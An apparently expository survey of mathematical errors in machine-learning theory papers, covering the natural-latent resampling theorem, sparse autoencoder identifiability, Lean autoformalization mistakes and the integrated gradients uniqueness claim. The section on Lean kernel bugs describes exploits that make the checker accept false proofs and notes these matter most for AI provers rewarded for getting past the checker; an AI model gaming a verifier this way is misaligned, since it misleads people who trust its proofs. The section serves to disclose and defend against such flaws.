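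For example, suppose a fire breaks out with a small probability b. A smoke alarm always rings when there is a fire, and it also rings by mistake with probability b. Let X₁ be whether there is a fire, let X₂ be whether the alarm rings, and let Λ equal X₁. One redundancy error is zero, because X₁ determines Λ. The other is 2b bits, because the alarm rings with probability 2b, and when it rings, one bit of uncertainty about Λ remains.

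Now resample from X₂. When the alarm is silent, Λ′ is "no fire", and when it rings, a fair coin decides. A person who knows only that there is no fire gives "Λ′ = fire" a probability of about b/2. If that person also hears the alarm, the probability jumps to one half. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that jump, which keeps growing as fires get rarer. The new error is about ¼ log₂(1/b) times the old one. The ratio is 2.6 if b is one in a thousand, 5.1 if it is one in a million, and 10.1 if it is one in a trillion. (The theorem assumed that no combination of values has probability zero. Giving the impossible combinations a negligible probability satisfies this and barely changes the figures.)

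The example is consistent with the conjecture about deterministic latents, because the fire is a deterministic latent with an error of just 2b bits. It only rules out proving the conjecture by resampling.

### How the error came to light

Before Gillen and Harwood's comment, both sides had seen numerical results that contradicted the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had tested it by numerical search and reported a worst case of about 8ε, just inside the bound. They attributed some noise in the plot to the optimizer. After learning of the flaw, they wrote that they had also found apparent counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, "but thought it was just numerical error". Gillen had made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code.

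The guess was reasonable, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and calculations that mix probabilities near 1 with minute ones often go wrong. In the fire example, the ratio passes 9 only when b is around 2 in 100 billion. A search that avoids such values finds no violation, and one that reaches them produces results that look like rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood settled the question by recomputing the divergences in sympy, a symbolic mathematics program that can carry as many digits as the user asks for. They found a bug in sympy that occasionally caused problems, and switched to Mathematica (Gillen and Harwood, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

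They had planned to try for the bounty, but when a proof closed it, they decided to work through that proof and improve the constant. They took about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to be sure of it. Soon after the theorem appeared, Gillen had commented that the first step "feels like magic" and made him suspicious, but that everything else made sense to him. Neither step looks wrong when read alone, because the scaling in the first is valid and the approximation in the second is standard and usually works for distributions that are close together.

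Few conference reviewers could spend that long on one proof. But the comment thread worked as review because two people happened to want a better constant. Without such readers, an error in a post can go uncorrected indefinitely.

The authors treated the comment as urgent and posted their progress beneath it. They wrote on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that they were now more than 80% confident that the flaw was "fundamental and fatal" for a large part of their theory. In later updates they considered other measures of error, proposed a replacement conjecture and refuted its most general form by numerical search. They then proved a narrower result with help from a language model. It limits how far the distribution moves when both redundancy conditions are imposed in turn, with distance measured from the original distribution instead of the resampled one used in the failed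 theorem.

### Changing the measure of error

The first full repair kept the theorem and replaced the KL divergence. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, published it on October 31. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

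M is always at least half of P and at least half of Q, so the ratio inside each logarithm is at most 2, and a rare event can't produce an enormous error. In the fire example, the error after resampling is about 0.9 times the original error, however rare fires are.

The square root of this divergence also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the new proof does not need the Taylor approximation that the old one used to get that property. If both original redundancy errors are ε, the new redundancy error is at most (2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε, the same bound as before. A similar bound holds for mediation, which the original theorem did not cover.

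Lorell's numerical tests on three binary variables found no violation, and neither did a search that a language model wrote for a reader. After the earlier episode, such tests are weak evidence, so confidence in the result has to come from the proof.

Whether this is the right repair depends on what the measure is for. The KL divergence measures how much worse prediction or compression gets when it uses the wrong distribution, and one reader argued that this makes it the natural choice for a theory about which concepts minds will settle on. It also fits with the rest of information theory, which the earlier work on natural latents relied on. Lorell left open whether to switch everything to the new measure.

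### A proof that nobody has written out

The conjecture about deterministic latents remained open for the KL divergence. In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood reported that they believed it but had failed to prove it. In their searches, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They had hoped to prove the conjecture using two crude deterministic latents that are always available, a blank one and a copy of one of the variables. The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of these.

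A commenter showed with a single example that this hope was false. In the example, two strings of bits have identical first halves and independent second halves. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, while the errors of the crude latents grow with the length of the strings.

Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two. Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof in the proof assistant Lean, after about a month of experiments with language models that wrote formal statements and proofs. The original post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, now links to it. Lorell proved that for any two observables with finitely many values, and any latent, there is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most 1,771 times the sum of the original latent's errors.

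Lorell gave no version in ordinary prose, so readers had to decide whether to trust an argument that nobody had followed. Lean had checked every step, but the formal statement might not have been the intended one. One reader had language models look for tricks, and another objected that a model reading AI-written text might slip into the same reasoning as the model that wrote it. Better evidence came from a reader who had formalized the conjecture independently, without AI, before Lorell's proof appeared. With a little connecting code, Lorell's proof also proved that version, and it passed a stricter checker than Lean's usual one.

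Another reader's attempt at the same problem shows why the formal check was valuable. This reader prompted Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for about two weeks, and it reported a similar result. When the reader pressed it to formalize the result, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times. After another week the reader gave up, unable to tell how much of the argument was real.

A constant of 1,771 is too large to be much use in practice. For two yes-or-no variables, the better of the two crude latents always has a total error of at most half a bit. The new theorem improves on that only if the stochastic latent's errors add up to less than about 0.0003 bits. Readers have since used AI to lower the constant, first to 698 and then to 96, which raises the threshold to about 0.005 bits. Another reader found that the constant must be at least 1.948. That is above both Gillen and Harwood's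 1.82 and the 1.838 that kept appearing in Lorell's tests, so numerical search had again missed the worst case.

It also matters that the theorem adds the errors together. One reader wanted a version in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and only the redundancy errors may grow. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, showed that this version is false. Its counterexample uses two bits that usually agree, and a stochastic latent that shows the first bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent has slightly less mediation error than a blank one, and 1% of the redundancy error of a full copy of the first bit. A deterministic latent can't show the bit only 1% of the time. To get mediation error as low as the stochastic latent's, it needs at least as much redundancy error as a full copy, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's.

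### Which claims stand

The resampling theorem is false for the KL divergence, whatever the constant, but true for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The implication from stochastic to deterministic latents now has a Lean proof, with a constant of 96 instead of the 9 in the withdrawn proof. The withdrawn proof explained where the deterministic latent comes from, but the Lean proof has not yet led to a readable explanation. Lorell still wants a simpler proof that shows how to build the latent.

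The error did not affect the translation theorems in *Natural Latents*, which don't depend on resampling. Those theorems do assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the probabilities of what they observe. An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, had shown that two agents' natural latents can differ greatly when they agree only approximately. In its example, one agent is almost certain that a channel copies a million bits faithfully, and the other is almost certain that the channel's output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the KL divergence between them is only about 50 bits, but one agent's natural latent contains all million bits and the other's is empty. A person and a neural network will never agree exactly, so applying the theorems to them requires some other measure of closeness or a further condition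 on the latents. The post proves a bound for one particular latent, built by resampling, but the bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

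## Sparse autoencoder identifiability: a weak assumption found by a proof assistant

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder without knowing a model's true concepts by training it twice on the same activations, with different random starting values, and comparing the two dictionaries. If only one dictionary has an item for legal terms, that item may be due more to chance than to the model.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls agreement between runs a "bare minimum" requirement for some uses. If two runs suggest different mechanisms inside a model, they cannot both be right. People also use dictionary items to steer and monitor models, which is risky if the next run might not find the same items. Agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, since two runs can share a mistake.

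Their paper, which appeared at ICML 2026, calls an autoencoder identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data must end with nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes. A code is the list of coefficients that the autoencoder assigns to an input. Two runs still match if their dictionary items are in a different order, or if an item's direction and the sign of its coefficient are both reversed.

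By this standard, ordinary autoencoders do poorly. Nelson and colleagues trained several on a 768-activation layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 4,096 items and was of the common TopK type, which uses a fixed number of items per input, in this case 40. When they paired the items from two runs, the paired items were about 36 degrees apart on average. On a typical input, the two runs shared only about 23 of their 40 active items.

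### Four items in a plane

Even two runs with identical dictionaries can disagree about which items are active. Suppose the dictionary contains these four items, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (2.2, 2) then has two exact descriptions:

2.2d₁ + 2d₂ = (2.2, 2)

2d₃ + 1d₄ = (1.6 + 0.6, 1.2 + 0.8) = (2.2, 2)

Both combinations use two items, so a limit on the number of items doesn't favour either. A penalty on the size of the coefficients would favour the second, whose coefficients add up to 3 instead of 4.2, but TopK autoencoders have no such penalty. If one run uses d₁ and d₂ and the other uses d₃ and d₄, a researcher will find different concepts in the same activation.

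The paper's impossibility theorem extends this example to any number k ≥ 2 of active items. It constructs a dictionary in which k items are perpendicular axes and two more lie in the plane of the last two axes, like d₃ and d₄ above. If one run learns an encoder whose reconstructions use that plane at all, another encoder reconstructs every input equally well but activates different items for some inputs.

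The theorem doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that theory shows autoencoders to be "highly unstable", with different runs likely to produce different dictionaries. It keeps the dictionary fixed, and it doesn't show that training tends to find a dictionary like the one it constructs. That dictionary is also extreme, because all its items lie in the same k dimensions. With 40 active items, it could reproduce only 40 of the 768 dimensions of Pythia's activations. The evidence that trained autoencoders are unstable comes from experiments.

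### When two runs must agree

The paper's main positive result, Theorem 3.6, gives conditions under which two runs must nearly agree. In words, they are:

- The items that are active on either of any two inputs are close to perpendicular.
- For every item, some pair of inputs has that item in common and no other. No two items always occur together.
- The reconstruction error never exceeds a small limit, ε.
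- For every set of items that are active together, the codes are diverse, meaning that the coefficients vary in every direction.
- The activations have bounded length, and each code is the best fit that its active items allow.

The exact form of the first condition is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where z is any code that uses only those items, Dz is the activation it describes, and δ is less than 1. The four items in the plane violate it, because 2.2d₁ + 2d₂ − 2d₃ − d₄ has length zero although none of its coefficients is zero. In classical theory the condition must hold for every possible set of items of a given size, which is infeasible to check in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets that actually occur.

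If both autoencoders meet all the conditions, the theorem says that their dictionaries and codes differ by an amount that shrinks to zero with ε. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a set S of k items that the first autoencoder activates together, and find k inputs that use S with very different codes. These inputs determine the k-dimensional space that S spans.
2. If the second autoencoder uses a single set T for all of these inputs, T must span nearly the same space.
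3. Two sets that share exactly one item in the first autoencoder then correspond to two sets that share exactly one item in the second, and those two items must nearly coincide.

### The gap that Lean exposed

After ICML accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalized its proofs in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that assumption A4, about diverse codes, was too weak for the second step.

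The original A4 required that, for every set of active items, the codes vary in every direction and some k of them form a matrix whose smallest singular value exceeds a threshold ζ. (This value is near zero when the codes almost fit into fewer than k dimensions.) The proof also needs the k inputs that produce these codes to share a set of active items in the second autoencoder, but A4 did not ensure this.

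The paper gives no counterexample, but a small one exists, and it shows that the theorem itself was false under the original assumption. Suppose each activation has four numbers, of which two are 1 or −1 and the others are 0. There are 24 such activations, all equally likely. The first autoencoder's dictionary consists of the four axes a₁ to a₄, and the second's consists of

h₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), h₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), h₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), h₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

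The items in each dictionary are exactly perpendicular, and both autoencoders can reproduce all 24 activations perfectly with two items each. For example:

(1, 1, 0, 0) = a₁ + a₂ = h₁ + h₃

(1, −1, 0, 0) = a₁ − a₂ = h₂ + h₄

The codes for a₁ and a₂ include (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the original A4 holds, as do the other assumptions. But the dictionaries don't match, because every h is 60 degrees from every axis, even allowing for reversed directions. The second step of the proof fails because the only inputs that use a₁ and a₂ in one autoencoder and h₁ and h₃ in the other are (1, 1, 0, 0) and its negative. These lie on one line, and many planes contain that line.

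The new A4 requires the codes for each active set to fill some region of positive volume. Formally, there must be a region G and a constant c > 0 such that

P(code lies in A) ≥ c × volume(A) for every part A of G

The second autoencoder can use only finitely many sets of items. These sets divide G into finitely many pieces, so at least one piece has positive volume. Any such piece contains k codes that point in clearly different directions, because codes close to a lower-dimensional space fill almost no volume. The new assumption excludes the 24 activations in the counterexample because they have zero volume.

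A more direct repair would have been to assume that the diverse inputs share a set in both autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues found this much less appealing because they wanted an assumption about a single model, not a pair.

The formalization also showed that two assumptions were unnecessary for the bounds: that codes are the best fit, and that no two items always occur together. It does not include the lemma that derives a shared, diverse batch of inputs from the new A4. Instead, the Lean theorem assumes a simplified version of the lemma's conclusion. The repair therefore has only an ordinary written proof, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge.

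### Does the new assumption hold?

Nelson and colleagues argue that the new A4 fails only in pathological cases, though they did not formalize this argument. For inputs with the same k active items, the code is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If the activations spread smoothly over a surface with at least k dimensions, the codes will normally fill a volume. The exceptions occur when, throughout the region where those items are active, the surface either has fewer than k dimensions or lines up with directions that the encoder ignores.

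The case with too few dimensions may not be rare. A TopK autoencoder uses 40 items for every input, even where activations vary in only ten ways. A language model also has a finite vocabulary and a limited text length, so it can produce only finitely many activations. Strictly speaking, these have no volume, so the smooth surface is an idealisation.

The limit on the reconstruction error is a bigger obstacle. The proof needs

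ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on δ. For 40 active items and activations of length 1, as in the experiments, even the most favourable values of ζ and δ give a limit of about 0.007. The lowest error that Nelson and colleagues report for Pythia is about 0.38, more than fifty times as high.

The repaired proof guarantees a far less favourable value of ζ. It divides the volume of G by the number of ways to choose 40 items from 4,096, which is about 10⁹⁶, and later raises a quantity no larger than the result to the 40th power. The limit on ε then falls below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. Under the theorem, two runs still agree in the limit of perfect reconstruction, but the bounds guarantee nothing about autoencoders of this size.

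The theorem did lead to changes in the design, which experiments can evaluate. One new version, iSAE, allows negative coefficients and penalises items that are far from perpendicular to each other. A second, iSAE-ME, also computes each code in five steps instead of one. "AbsTopK" in the table allows negative coefficients but makes no other change. Overlap is the number of items active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

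| Data | Autoencoder | Squared error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Artificial | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

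On artificial data built from known directions, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable, even though its error of about 0.03 exceeds the theorem's limit. On Pythia, it has the lowest error but also the least similar dictionaries and the smallest overlap. The most stable autoencoder on Pythia is AbsTopK, which lacks the penalty that the theorem inspired. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution on real activations.

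### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to compare that statement with the paper. Nelson and colleagues formalized probability-free versions of both theorems and added a guide that explains each line of the Lean statements to readers who don't know Lean.

A small translation error can change a theorem. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes one from a project to formalize results about prime numbers. An AI tool translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean, which rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n. For n = 100, that is 100 instead of 1,000. The translation had "looked" right to Tao, and AlphaProof, an AI prover, quickly proved the mistranslated inequality. Someone on the project later noticed the error.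 Tao remarks that a human might have found the inequality suspiciously easy to prove.

Tao expects such mistakes to show up when other parts of the project use the faulty inequality, provided the final theorems are stated correctly. This protects intermediate steps, but no later step can expose a mistranslation in a paper's main theorem, so people have to read that theorem carefully.

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) reports three more faulty statements from a project that formalized textbook results in statistical learning theory, the study of how well a learned rule works on new data. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which can fail when the curve rises and falls. The AI agent missed all three in several rounds of checking, and people caught them by constructing counterexamples.

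Zhang and colleagues call the successful proof of a false statement the most dangerous failure they saw. But in these three cases the agent never finished a proof. It kept leaving in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, and proposing ever larger changes. Lean should reject any proof of a false statement, so a false translation usually leads to a proof nobody can finish. The error in Tao's inequality was harder to detect because the mistranslated version was true. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the agent keeps getting stuck.

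### Bugs in the checker

Lean can also accept a false statement if its kernel, the small program that makes the final check, has a bug. Several such bugs were found in the summer of 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use this bug to make the kernel accept any statement.

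Days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to an account that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking untrusted proofs, also failed to catch the bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

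The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists more bug fixes from the next month. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one of the bugs after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. Nanoda caught both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the bugs.

Some flaws in Lean lie outside its kernel. The security company Trail of Bits exploited one in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, using a function that extracts part of a text. By Lean's definition, extracting from an enormously distant position gives an empty text, but the compiled version of the function returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any theorem follows. This trick can be detected because Lean lists the compiler among the things the proof relies on.

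These false proofs were built on purpose, so the bugs are a minor worry for authors who check their own work in good faith. The bugs matter more for proofs written by AI systems that developers reward for getting past the checker. The natural defence is to run several independent checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena now tests checkers on both valid and invalid proofs.

### Lean proofs for theory papers

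Despite these limits, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that researchers routinely publish Lean proofs alongside suitable results in machine learning theory, particularly self-contained results about simplified models.

Their own paper is an example. It studies tree tensor networks, a simplified model in which some functions are very hard to learn, and shows that training on these functions need not get stuck in bad local minima, points that no small change improves but that are not the best overall. Three commercial language models wrote and reviewed the Lean proofs of the two main theorems. This process uncovered one slip in a step that shrinks each connection in the network to the smallest size the target function needs. When the target is zero everywhere, that size is zero, but the paper's definition requires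 it to be positive. The authors added a separate argument for this case.

Furman and colleagues themselves compared the two formal theorems with the paper, but did not read the generated proofs line by line. They left out another result because formalizing the mathematics it relies on was beyond the project's scope. They also acknowledge that whether a simplified model's assumptions capture anything real remains an empirical question. A Lean proof of a general theorem can't settle this, though researchers can sometimes prove a bound directly from the weights of a particular network.

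*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that guides authors through the process and asks them whenever a statement is ambiguous or a repair would change a main result. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers:

- In a paper on the effects of treatments during extreme events, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. In one counterexample, a main formula gave 3/2 where the true value was 3/4. All seven have Lean proofs after repairs, some of which weaken the result.
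- In a paper on optimal transport, all twelve results held as printed.
- In a paper on neural causal models, 15 of the 29 results needed some revision. The tool proved 20 and refuted two that no repair could save, neither of them a main result.

Overall, 20 of the 48 results needed revision, but three papers by the tool's developers are not enough to estimate how often results need revision in general. In the first paper, several of the errors came from two faulty results that others depended on.

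Good records of how long formalization takes are rare. According to *PaperFormalizer*, formalizing a research paper by hand can take weeks, even for someone fluent in both Lean and the subject. Zhang and colleagues spent about 500 hours supervising an AI agent that produced roughly 30,000 lines of Lean, much of which later projects can reuse. Furman and colleagues kept no complete record of time or cost.

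Few theorems about AI safety have been formalized so far. An early one is about debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates that an honest system can win without an impractical amount of computation. In the formalized version, Alice and Bob work through a long calculation that involves chance. At each step, Alice gives the probability that the next result is 1. If Bob accepts it, they draw the result at random with that probability. If he objects, a judge called Vera checks that one step and the debate ends. By the theorem, such a debate reaches the correct answer with a guaranteed probability, as long as small changes in the answers to the calculation's queries have only a limited effect on its outcome.

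Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called this "a fairly simple theorem" and reported no error in the paper. The Lean version is slightly stronger than the original because it makes a weaker assumption about how stable the calculation is, according to the description in Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. It proves that the debate gives the right answer, but it doesn't cover memory use and measures time only by counting queries. Experiments would have to test whether human judgments are consistent enough to stand in for those queries.

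## Integrated gradients: a uniqueness theorem borrowed from economics

Integrated gradients is a widely used attribution method, partly because of a claim that it is nearly the only acceptable one. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method at ICML in 2017, based this claim on a theorem from economics. The theorem is correct for its original economic problem, but it does not apply to neural networks. Another ICML paper gave a counterexample in 2022.

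### The method and its axioms

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. This solves the problem with the tiny network whose output levels off at x = 1. Between x = 0 and x = 2 its slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest. The average slope is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets the full credit of 1. In practice a program samples the slope at 20 to 300 points.

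The argument for the method rests on five axioms:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the total change in output from the baseline to the input.
- **Linearity:** if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
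- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

The last axiom excludes some earlier methods, among them layer-wise relevance propagation.

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. A path method follows some path γ and credits each feature with the change in output that comes from that feature's own movement:

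∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, a uniqueness claim they took from a 2004 paper on cost sharing by the economist Eric Friedman. They also claimed that, among path methods, only the one that uses the straight path preserves symmetry.

### Two ways to credit a box

Suppose a model computes the volume F = x₁²·x₂ of a box with a square base of side x₁ and height x₂. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), so x₁ and x₂ both equal α along the straight path. The slope in x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which integrates to 2/3, and the slope in x₂ is x₁² = α², which integrates to 1/3.

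The two numbers can also change one at a time. If x₁ changes first, the volume stays at zero until the height, x₂, grows, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging the two paths gives each number a credit of 1/2.

Averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which also satisfies all five axioms. So integrated gradients can be unique only among methods that use a single path, as Sundararajan and colleagues noted in a remark. Their objections to the Shapley value were mostly practical. A picture with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders, and many of the half-changed pictures are unlike anything in the training data. They also gave the example of a network that computes the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with input (1, 3). The straight path gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally, and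 they called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

### What the economic theorem assumed

In a cost-sharing problem, several towns might build a water supply together and split the cost. Each xᵢ is a town's demand, F(x) is the total cost, and the attribution is the town's share of the bill. The 2017 paper's only justification for borrowing Friedman's theorem was a remark that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

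*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) lists the differences that this remark omits. Friedman's cost functions vary smoothly, start at zero and never fall when demand rises, and no town's share of the cost can be negative. A network's output has kinks, and it can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative.

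Friedman proved that, under his conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if every feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without reversing direction. This characterization fails for neural networks, as a short counterexample shows.

Let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and take a detour:

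1. Go from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Only x₂ moves and the output stays at 0, so x₂ gets 0.
2. Go from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Only x₁ moves and the output rises to 1, so x₁ gets 1.
3. Go from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Only x₂ moves and the output falls back to 0, so x₂ gets −1.

The attributions are (1, −1). They sum to 0, the difference between the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 0), as completeness requires. The detour also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, because every path method does. But a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) must keep x₂ at 0. The output is 0 along such a path, so every monotone path, and every average of monotone paths, gives attributions of (0, 0).

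The four axioms allow a method that nobody would want, one that assigns −1 to a feature whose value never changed. Economists don't need an axiom to exclude such a method because they define cost shares as nonnegative.

If "path methods" includes paths that turn back, the detour is itself a path method and so is not a counterexample to the claim. Friedman's theorem does not support this broader claim, because it covers only monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the broader claim is true.

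Adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity restored the original claim. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards the input values. In the example, the output stays at 0 during any such move, so the axiom rules out the attribution of −1.

The proof writes the network F as the difference between two cost functions. Suppose F has two inputs, the baseline is zero, the output there is zero, and no slope of F is ever below −5. Then F + 5x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ never decrease as either input increases, so Friedman's theorem applies to both. By linearity, the attributions for F are the attributions for the first function minus those for the second. This argument works for smooth networks, and a second theorem covers networks with kinks, provided that the paths don't run along the kinks.

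By then, two papers from 2020, both co-written by Sundararajan, had made the same mistake when they imported cost-sharing results, and Lundstrom and colleagues gave counterexamples to both. One paper stated that any method that satisfies linearity and ignores changes of units can be written as the difference between two valid cost-sharing solutions. The counterexample has a single feature and a method that reports F(x′) − F(x), which is the correct value with its sign reversed. The method meets both conditions but never gives a valid cost share, because its shares of a rising cost are never positive.

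### The faults in the symmetry theorem

Lerma and Lucas had criticized the second claim, that only the straight path preserves symmetry, a year earlier in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (March 2021). They pointed out that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, so for all other inputs the path may curve without violating the axiom.

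*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives a compact example for two features with values between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If both features change by the same amount, the exponents are equal and the path is straight, so the method preserves symmetry. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, ½), the exponents are 1 and ¼, so the second feature changes mostly near the start of the path. For F = x₁x₂, this path attributes 0.4 to the first feature and 0.1 to the second, while the straight path attributes 0.25 to each.

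The original proof was also flawed. It relies on a function of two features that is defined as 0 when the smaller feature is at most a, and as (b − a)² when the larger is at least b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the point (0.1, 0.9) meets both conditions, so the function would have to equal both 0 and 0.16 there.

Lerma and Lucas proved a narrower statement. If two features start at the same value and end at the same value, a strictly monotone path treats them symmetrically for every suitable function exactly when they stay equal all along the path. Their proof contains a slip in a function that climbs from 0 to v − u and should then stay level. They set the level to v, so with u = 0.2 and v = 0.6 the function jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. Replacing v with v − u removes the jump.

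Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof that integrated gradients is complete. The 2017 paper required only that the output be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give it an attribution of 0 instead of 1. Common networks don't behave like this because their slopes are bounded, and Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions of that kind. Their proof still requires the slopes to exist almost everywhere along the path. For a network that computes the larger of x₁ and x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink, so the attributions are undefined.

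Lerma and Lucas called their own curved path artificial and saw no reason to replace the straight path, which is the simplest.

### Four correct theorems and what they buy

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that each of these sets of conditions singles out integrated gradients:

- The method uses a single monotone path, preserves symmetry, and gives the same attributions when someone changes a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match.
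- The method satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and the rule about units. It is also proportional: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the feature's value.
- The method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, and respects comparisons of slopes. If one model's slope in one feature is never greater than another model's slope in some feature, the attribution per unit of change is no greater either. (Networks with kinks need a slightly stronger condition.)
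- For smooth models, the method divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, and its attributions for successive polynomial approximations of a model approach its attributions for the model itself.

These theorems are sound, but each needs at least one axiom that people can reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for investors who pool their money than for the inputs of a model. The last set of axioms comes close to assuming the answer. For the box, it assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂ because the exponents are 2 and 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend this with a more lopsided case, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where they consider shares of 100/101 and 1/101 more equitable than the equal split given by the Shapley value.

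Whether exponents should matter is less clear than that case suggests. Suppose the person who prepares the data records the area of the base, u = x₁², instead of its side. The volume is now u·x₂, and integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. The box and the model's output haven't changed, but the base's share has fallen from two thirds to half. The rule about units doesn't prevent this, because it covers only rescaling and shifting. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit whether the data records the side or the area.

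Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that there is probably no single best attribution method. They read the extra axioms as describing when integrated gradients is preferable. This result is useful but much weaker than the one in the 2017 paper seemed to be.

### SHAP and the meaning of absence

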